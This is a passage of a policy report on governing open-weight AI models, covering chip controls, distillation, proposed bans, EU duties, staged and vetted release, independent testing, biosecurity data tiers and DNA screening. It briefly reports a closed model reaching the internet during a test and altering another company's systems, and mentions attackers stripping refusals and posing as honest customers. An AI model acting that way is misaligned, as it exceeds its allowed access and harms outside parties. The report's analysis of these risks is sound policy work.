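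The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

A group of that size performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 40 per cent of its top speed, a typical rate in training. It would need a little over a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. The rule could therefore seriously slow a company that depends on rented chips to build a leading model.

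It would not stop that company from improving a model it already has, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into the much more dangerous GLM-5.3.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain for much the same reason as the Fable order's. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service, not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doubted it already had that power. The bill has not become law. BIS scheduled the new rule to take effect on 19 November and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

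The administration has also been loosening other chip controls. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. At the start of December, members of both parties were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. One of the proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

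Moonshot and Z.ai trained their models despite years of chip controls, so the controls have not prevented strong Chinese open-weight models. The controls may still have delayed these models, but nobody can observe how short the capability lag would have been if Chinese companies could have bought any chips they wanted.

### Action against distillation

A developer can make up for scarce chips by distilling a stronger model. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese groups of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The method requires tens of thousands of questions or more, so the provider has a chance to notice. To avoid detection, Chinese developers allegedly used fake accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

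OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to catch such campaigns. A Republican bill from April would have the government identify the companies responsible and consider sanctions, according to The Straits Times article *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Congressional investigators were still asking for stronger action in November.

Action against distillation could lengthen the capability lag without restricting American defenders' own use of models, which is an advantage over the June order. Its effect depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, which outsiders cannot tell. Kimi K3's relatively poor hacking scores are consistent with heavy distillation from a filtered American model, but there are other possible explanations. Stricter account checks could exclude some honest foreign researchers.

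### Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an inquiry in April into American companies' use of Chinese models and published their report on 20 November. It examines Airbnb, which used Alibaba's models in customer support; DoorDash, which had approved several Chinese model families; and Anysphere, which had built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

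All three gave practical reasons for their choice, including price, speed and the freedom to adapt a model. Hosted American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August, open-weight models received 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, and most of those models were Chinese. The true share of open-weight models may be higher, because OpenRouter does not count usage by companies that run a model on their own machines.

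The report makes twelve recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they include banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. A government order made public in October had already barred DeepSeek's models from civilian agencies. The wider bans were still proposals in December, and Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships when Democrats take control of the House in January.

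The report is weaker on what the danger is. It warns that ordinary security tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, objects that this is true of any AI system and that companies should take precautions wherever a model comes from. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted. Hidden faults endanger the people who use a model, and banning it from government offices would not make it less useful to criminals.

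A ban could remove a tool from defenders. If it covered security work in critical infrastructure, a water company would have to investigate a break-in without GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used when hosted models refused to help, while the intruder could keep using it. The harm would be small if a comparable American open-weight model were available, and the committees want the government to help create one with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training.

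That initiative could also shorten the time defenders have to prepare. If American developers are allowed to train open-weight models on the outputs of the best closed models, the open models could catch up sooner, and attackers could download them too. Uren praises the initiative on economic grounds, but the safety question that Amodei raised in July still needs an answer.

Like the July letter, industry's response has focused on the benefits of open-weight models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, saying they lower costs across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

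### The First Amendment

In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says a general ban on Chinese open-weight models might also violate the constitutional protection of speech, since anyone can already find the models online. He and another analyst, Daniel Remler, think it would be more practical to discourage government suppliers from using these models and to publish what is known about the models' security risks.

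No court has settled whether weights are speech, and the withdrawn opinion in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case covered only source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections either way. In the encryption case, the judges objected to vague standards, open-ended delays and the lack of court review. The June letter to Anthropic would be a poor model for such a licensing system because it was confidential and did not say what Anthropic had to do to get its models back.

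### European duties for open models

The European Union regulates a model's provider before and after release, and does not ban open weights. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

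Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but this exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass the threshold after about

10²⁵ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion in 2024, so a model of K3's size very probably qualifies.

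The Act is less effective once other people have the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but the provider cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

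The duties could still help before publication, because a developer that has to look for dangerous capabilities may filter its training data better or decide to keep a model closed. That depends on whether Chinese developers care enough about European customers to comply.

### China's interest in open release

The Chinese government has promoted open release as industrial policy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for supporting open-source communities. The House report describes the low prices and wide distribution of Chinese models as an attempt to make other countries dependent on them. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release weights, since free weights attract users who might not trust a service hosted in China.

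The Chinese government's support for open models appears to have limits. In September 2025, Chinese standards officials published a revised safety framework that lists open models as a source of risk. By the summer of 2026, the government was considering restrictions on overseas access to China's leading models, according to Outlook India. It had not announced a general ban by December.

If Beijing closed its best models, defenders abroad and most criminals would stop receiving new versions. Hackers who work for the Chinese state would presumably keep their access. Foreign defenders would then have to use older models against better-equipped attackers, unless an American or European developer had published a replacement.

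### What can still affect published weights

Most of these measures can affect only future releases. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, but not if they target weights that are already public.

| Measure | Possible effect on future models | Effect on weights already published |
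|---|---|---|
| Licences for closed weights | Makes legal transfers abroad harder | None |
| Orders against hosted models | Can cut off a model at once | None |
| Chip controls | Make large training runs slower and more expensive | Can limit large-scale use by companies the rules cover |
| Action against distillation | Removes a shortcut to the frontier | None |
| Bans on government use | Reduce demand | Bind agencies and contractors, not attackers |
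| EU duties | Require testing and protection before release | Can remove official copies from the European market |

A government could also order American websites to remove a model. Hugging Face would have to obey, and a casual user might not look any further. Anyone more determined could download the file from a Chinese site or get it from somebody who had kept a copy.

Chips are harder to copy than weights, so chip controls have the best chance of affecting a published model. However, the November limit is far too high to stop a private group from running Kimi K3, even if the group belonged to a company the rule covers. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would use only about a third of the allowance, even if each counted as four H100s. A limit low enough to cover the eight chips on which K3 can run would also cover many ordinary businesses, and it still wouldn't apply to the smaller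 distilled models that run on a personal computer.

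## Ways of distributing models and data short of full release or a ban

Governments can do little about weights that are already public, so most useful decisions come before publication. Developers can release a model in stages, keep it on their own computers and check who uses it, give it to defenders first, or hold it back until it has been independently tested or is old. All of these can delay attackers, but most also delay some defenders.

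### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known staged release. The company published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. It looked for signs of misuse between stages, and said when it released the full model that it had found no strong evidence of any. Two students at Brown University had already rebuilt the full model by August, so waiting until November kept little from anyone with moderate skill and some computing power.

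Developers now tend to vary the kind of access instead of the size of the model. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has published a plan that starts with a monitored API and ends with the release of full weights. According to SmarterX, the plan widens access only when the evidence supports it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes a similar approach for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai first had selected security partners test the model, then gave customers hosted access, and finally published the weights.

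Staged release is useful only if a bad result at one stage can cancel the next, and early stages provide limited evidence. Suppose 300 people use a hosted model for a month and none misuses it. Even if the provider would have noticed any misuse, this rules out only a misuse rate above about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If a million people downloaded the weights, a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 people misusing the model. Early users are also probably more honest than later ones, and they cannot remove the safeguards as someone with the weights can.

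Staged release can also become a formality when a company has already promised a release date. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on the date it had promised, four days after British and American testers reported that the model could attack weakly defended networks.

### Checking the identity of users

A provider of hosted access can ask customers to verify their identity before they use a model's more dangerous capabilities. This makes it harder for people to open a new account after the provider closes their old one. Zhang gives Anthropic's identity checks for Claude as an example, and notes that some companies' safety policies would restrict a model that crosses a lower danger threshold to verified users.

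Giving verified customers access to a hosted model favours defenders if the provider can recognise misuse and attackers have no comparable model to run privately. But verifying a customer's identity does not establish their intentions. The spies in the GTG-1002 campaign claimed to work for a security company, and the groups accused of distilling American models allegedly used fake accounts. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model may also let them train away its refusals. Honest users may be unable to use the model because they lack the right documents, live in a country the provider does not serve, or have data they cannot send to another company.

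Biological design models pose another difficulty because many come from university laboratories that have no customer service staff. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would match the checks on users to a model's danger, using four risk levels. The lowest level includes a model that predicts which proteins interact, and the highest includes one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with laboratory data. Depending on the level, a user might face no checks or might have to document a project and work under an institution's supervision.

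*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, praises the framework but doubts that laboratories will adopt it. University promotion committees have only recently begun to value openly published software, and most would give less credit for a restricted release. Someone also has to pay to host the model for years. Unless a funder covers those costs and counts managed access as a publication, a young researcher has good reasons to post the weights.

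### Giving defenders access first

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected defenders hosted access to AI models. Glasswing found flaws far faster than volunteers could repair them. The approach therefore works best when the chosen organisations maintain software that many others use and have enough staff to fix the flaws.

A developer could instead let vetted users download the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests this for models that are too dangerous to publish but have clear scientific benefits. It compares the approach to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive records only to approved researchers. A vetted download would have suited Hugging Face in July because the company wanted to keep its attack log and stolen credentials on its own machines.

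However, each download is another chance of a leak, and one leak is enough to make the model public. If 200 organisations each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the total rises quickly for any plausible value. Özcan and colleagues also propose sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without obtaining its weights. A sandbox greatly reduces the chance of a leak, but is little use to a company that cannot send its data there.

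### Publishing only after an independent test

A developer could publish a model only after outside testers have judged the risk acceptable. Testers of an open-weight model need the weights themselves, because they have to remove the safeguards and retrain the model as an attacker would.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* gives an example of what can go wrong when test results arrive late. A contractor's error let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after releasing the model. Because the model was closed, Meta could still have withdrawn it. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and the article argues that this version should face the same tests.

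Testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) might not currently prevent the release of an open-weight model. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that CAISI's 30-day early access period is voluntary and covers only closed models. CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models, but usually after their release. Mandatory testing might not prevent a release either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework under which CAISI would have to test every frontier model but could not block any of them. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed the testing deadline, so understaffing at CAISI could lead to models being released untested.

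Even a tester with enough staff and the power to refuse can be wrong. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If testers fail to make a model dangerous, they may just not have tried hard enough. A provider can correct such a mistake later if it hosts the model, but not once it has released the weights, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence for open weights.

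Critics, including David Sacks, also suspect that companies with closed models want rules that smaller competitors cannot meet, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). This worry is reasonable, because a test that costs the same for everyone is a much larger burden for a university than for OpenAI. The November framework would partly address it by requiring the most intensive tests only for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and much simpler tests for models well behind them.

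### Waiting until a model is old

A developer could publish each model after a fixed delay, once it has something better to sell. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* observes that leading American companies do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors would distil them. The delay would at least allow time to learn what a model can do. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back, but accepts that a leading model may pose unfamiliar risks, while those of older models are better understood.

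In cybersecurity, delaying a model's release gives defenders time to search their systems with newer models and fix the flaws the older one would find. Publishing the older model then gives attackers little. It also adds little if an equally capable open model already exists. In biology, a delay may not reduce the danger, since a virus the model helped design would be just as hard to treat a year later.

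Anyone with the weights of an old American model could give it new skills by training it further, as Z.ai did to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. Waiting a fixed period, such as twelve months, before publishing a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing it again. An old model may also be too weak for defenders if attackers have stolen or rented a newer one.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

A new dataset can make models that are already public more dangerous, so data needs separate rules. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes restricting a small share of new data about viruses. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much the data would help an AI model learn dangerous skills. The levels are named after the safety levels of biological laboratories but do not correspond to them.

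Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper with several of the same authors, set out the levels and controls in detail:

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloading |
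| BDL-2 | Measurements of traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity, physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Measurements of how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or medicines | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains, from families that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening of users, with the strictest monitoring |

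For data in the top two levels, researchers would send a program to where the data is stored instead of downloading the data. The program would run on isolated computers, and staff would check the results before releasing them. British health researchers already study patient records this way. But a biologist who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take the model's weights off those computers, which is a severe restriction in a field that expects researchers to share their models.

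An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting any data, and a local committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal. The rules would apply to private companies as well as researchers with government grants, but would not cover data that is already public.

The drawbacks are mostly delay and expense. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that scientists find some of the decisions arbitrary. Secure environments are expensive, particularly if they must contain enough chips to train AI models, so the proposal asks Congress to fund a shared one, which small laboratories might have to pay to use.

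Delay would do the most harm at the start of an epidemic. The University of Virginia academic returns to the proposal in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and companies were using related data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some early experiments, such as those on how mutations affect the virus's binding to human cells, could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The proposal would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to recognise the outbreak's importance before anyone knew how far it would spread. An automatic exception, triggered for instance when health authorities report a new human virus, would avoid most of this delay.

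It is also uncertain how much protection the levels would provide. They are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are particularly useful for training a dangerous model. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues concede that some models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive, and that their levels would need revision if sequences proved enough to train a dangerous model. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that other experts doubt such restrictions would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often use widely available data. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes restored only part of what its developers had left out, so the published experiments cannot settle the question.

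More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says they endorsed the framework, but according to the papers, they supported only the general idea. If controls worked, they could make publishing biological models safer, since fewer people would have the data to retrain the models for harm.

### How IBBIS shares the Paraphrase data

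Researchers have already used tiered access for a Microsoft study in which AI-redesigned proteins got past the software that checks DNA orders, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and worked with four DNA synthesis companies to repair the software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*.

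The scientists wanted to let others check their results without giving everyone a list of sequences that might get past the screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the solution they arranged with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. The paper is public, but researchers who want the sensitive data or code apply to IBBIS, giving their identity, employer and purpose, and experts review the request. The material is divided into several tiers by how hazardous it is, and successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive any.

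Officials looked for an arrangement like this during the 2012 bird flu dispute but failed to find one. It was easier here because the public paper could serve as the warning, few people needed the rest, and the companies had begun fixing their software before publication. Reviewing requests for a dataset that thousands of laboratories used every day would take a much larger staff.

IBBIS cannot keep the method from experts, because the design software was open source and a skilled group could generate its own variants. The arrangement mainly stops people who could use a finished list of variants but not produce one. It would also fail if an approved user leaked the files, or if reviews took so long that screening companies could not test their fixes.

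### Screening DNA orders and repairing software

Other measures protect people without limiting who gets a model. Someone who designs a virus on a computer usually needs to buy DNA, whichever model they used. Companies that make DNA can therefore screen each order for known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to order.

Screening DNA orders works only if nearly every supplier takes part. It began as a voluntary industry standard in 2009, according to *ADAPT*, and a customer turned away by one company can look for another that does not screen. Cost is no longer a good reason for suppliers to skip screening, since *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* lists two free systems, one from IBBIS and one called SecureDNA. SecureDNA encrypts both the orders and the list of dangerous sequences, so that customers keep their designs secret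 and nobody can use the list as a guide to weapons. Laboratories can also make DNA on their own small machines, which would need built-in screening software.

AI may slowly weaken this defence, because most screening looks for similarity to known sequences. Existing tools could still detect the bacteriophage genomes generated by the Evo models, which were close enough to natural ones. But the developers of SecureDNA, in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, expect advances in protein design to undermine screening gradually. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict a protein's function even when its sequence is unfamiliar, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case.

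The Paraphrase study shows that a small number of companies can, within a few weeks, patch the software that checks DNA orders. Comparing viruses with software flaws can hide this advantage of screening, because nobody can patch human immunity that quickly. Screening gives biology at least one defence that can improve as fast as software.

In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to shorten the time between finding a flaw and installing the fix. Governments and large companies could pay the maintainers of shared software, test updates automatically, and replace hospital equipment that no longer receives them. Faster fixes help against every attacker, including one with a stolen or secret model. This approach fails when an organisation cannot stop a machine to update it, or when an attacker works out the flaw from the fix before users install it.

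### Spending a temporary lead on adaptation

Helen Toner's adaptation buffer combines the two approaches by using the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it. If a developer keeps a model private for six months and hospitals do nothing to prepare, the developer has only postponed the same attack.

The time defenders need varies more than the time they have. The recent lag of roughly four to seven months in hacking may be enough for a large software company to repair its products, but not for volunteers with a long queue of reports. The same lag would be too short for a pandemic, even in good conditions. The United States first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists shared the virus's genome, and most people waited longer for a dose.

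The most serious objection to relying on adaptation is that one engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before any specific defence existed, as Amodei argued in July. By contrast, a society can recover from a wave of ransomware and learn from it.

Toner's supporters can answer that withholding a model does not solve this problem, since other developers will eventually reach the same capability. That is true of a permanent ban, but it does not justify publishing the model now. Even an imperfect delay is valuable if a capability could cause a catastrophe and defenders need five years to prepare. In that case, developers would have more reason to keep the capability out of open models altogether, and governments would have more reason to start on defences that work against many viruses, such as cleaner air, disease monitoring and stocks of good masks. These defences take so long to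 put in place that waiting for the capability to appear before starting would waste most of the buffer.

### Who would set the threshold

All of these options require a rule for deciding which models are too dangerous to publish, and today each developer makes its own. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra tests, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

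The November 2026 framework, by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, would still leave the decision to the developer. The developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what a well-resourced group could make it do by retraining it, then weighs these against society's ability to withstand the harm. If the model is acceptable even after hostile retraining, it is in the green zone and the developer can publish its weights. A yellow-zone model gets a staged or restricted release, and a red-zone model stays unpublished. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, an open model would reach the yellow or red zone at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

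It is sensible to include society's defences in the framework, because the same hacking model does less damage once people have repaired their systems. But published weights reach every country at once, and a developer might judge the risk by the best-prepared countries. The framework also relies on an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.ai has a commercial interest in which zone its models fall into. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of a carefully staged release, yet the published model could still turn Firefox's fixes into working exploits.

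*Beyond the Binary* proposes giving public bodies more say over model release. Government AI safety institutes would set thresholds with the help of specialists in fields such as biology, and developers would have to show that a model meets them. Developers could do this with a safety case, which makes precise claims about a model and supports each with test results and argument. Özcan and colleagues do not say what the thresholds should be. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

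The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish more models in exchange for legal protection when they discuss security threats with rivals. Company lawyers are wary of such discussions because of competition law, as Just Security explains. To get the protection, companies would have to agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had approved each one. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, since they must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and not too useful to companies that want to copy frontier models. These requirements can conflict, because publishing a model that is better at hacking than every open alternative gives attackers something new. A model that is better only at other skills, such as translation, would avoid this problem, so evaluators should test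 dangerous skills separately from general ability.

None of these three plans would force a Chinese developer to comply. The framework is voluntary, the safe harbour applies to companies that want American legal protection, and *Beyond the Binary* relies on cooperation between national institutes. Binding laws can reach further. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act applies to a foreign model as soon as someone makes it available in Europe, for instance on Hugging Face. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes a mandatory American review for any company that releases a frontier model in the United States. The EU or the United States could fine a company that does business in its territory, but neither could make a company in Beijing hand over its weights for testing before publishing them in China.

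A national threshold can keep domestic developers from publishing a dangerous capability first. But it gives defenders much less time if a foreign developer publishes an equivalent soon afterwards, so a government that sets a threshold also needs either an agreement with the other main producers or defences that work even if those producers publish.

| Option | Helps defenders more when | Fails when |
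|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Early results can cancel the next stage, and no equivalent model appears meanwhile | The publication date is fixed, or early users reveal little about later ones |
| Hosted access with identity checks | The provider can recognise misuse, and attackers have no good private model | Attackers pose as honest customers, or refusals block urgent defence |
| Hosted access for vetted defenders | They maintain widely used software and can repair it quickly | Reports outnumber repairs, or users do not install them |
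| Vetted downloads | A few trusted organisations need to keep their data in-house | One copy leaks |
| Release after independent testing | Testers have the weights, enough time and the power to refuse | Testers miss a danger, or a foreign developer publishes without a test |
| Delayed release of older models | Defenders have already fixed what the model can exploit, or equal open models exist | Retraining adds new skills, or no defence exists yet |
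| Tiered access to data | The data is new, expensive to reproduce and needed by few people | Public data is an adequate substitute, or reviews delay urgent research |
| DNA synthesis screening | Nearly all suppliers take part and update their software | Attackers find an unscreened supplier or an unrecognisable design |
| Faster patching | Repairs reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws | Equipment cannot be updated, or maintainers have no time |
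| Adaptation during a delay | Defenders can finish preparing before the capability spreads | Preparation takes years and a single attack could be catastrophic |
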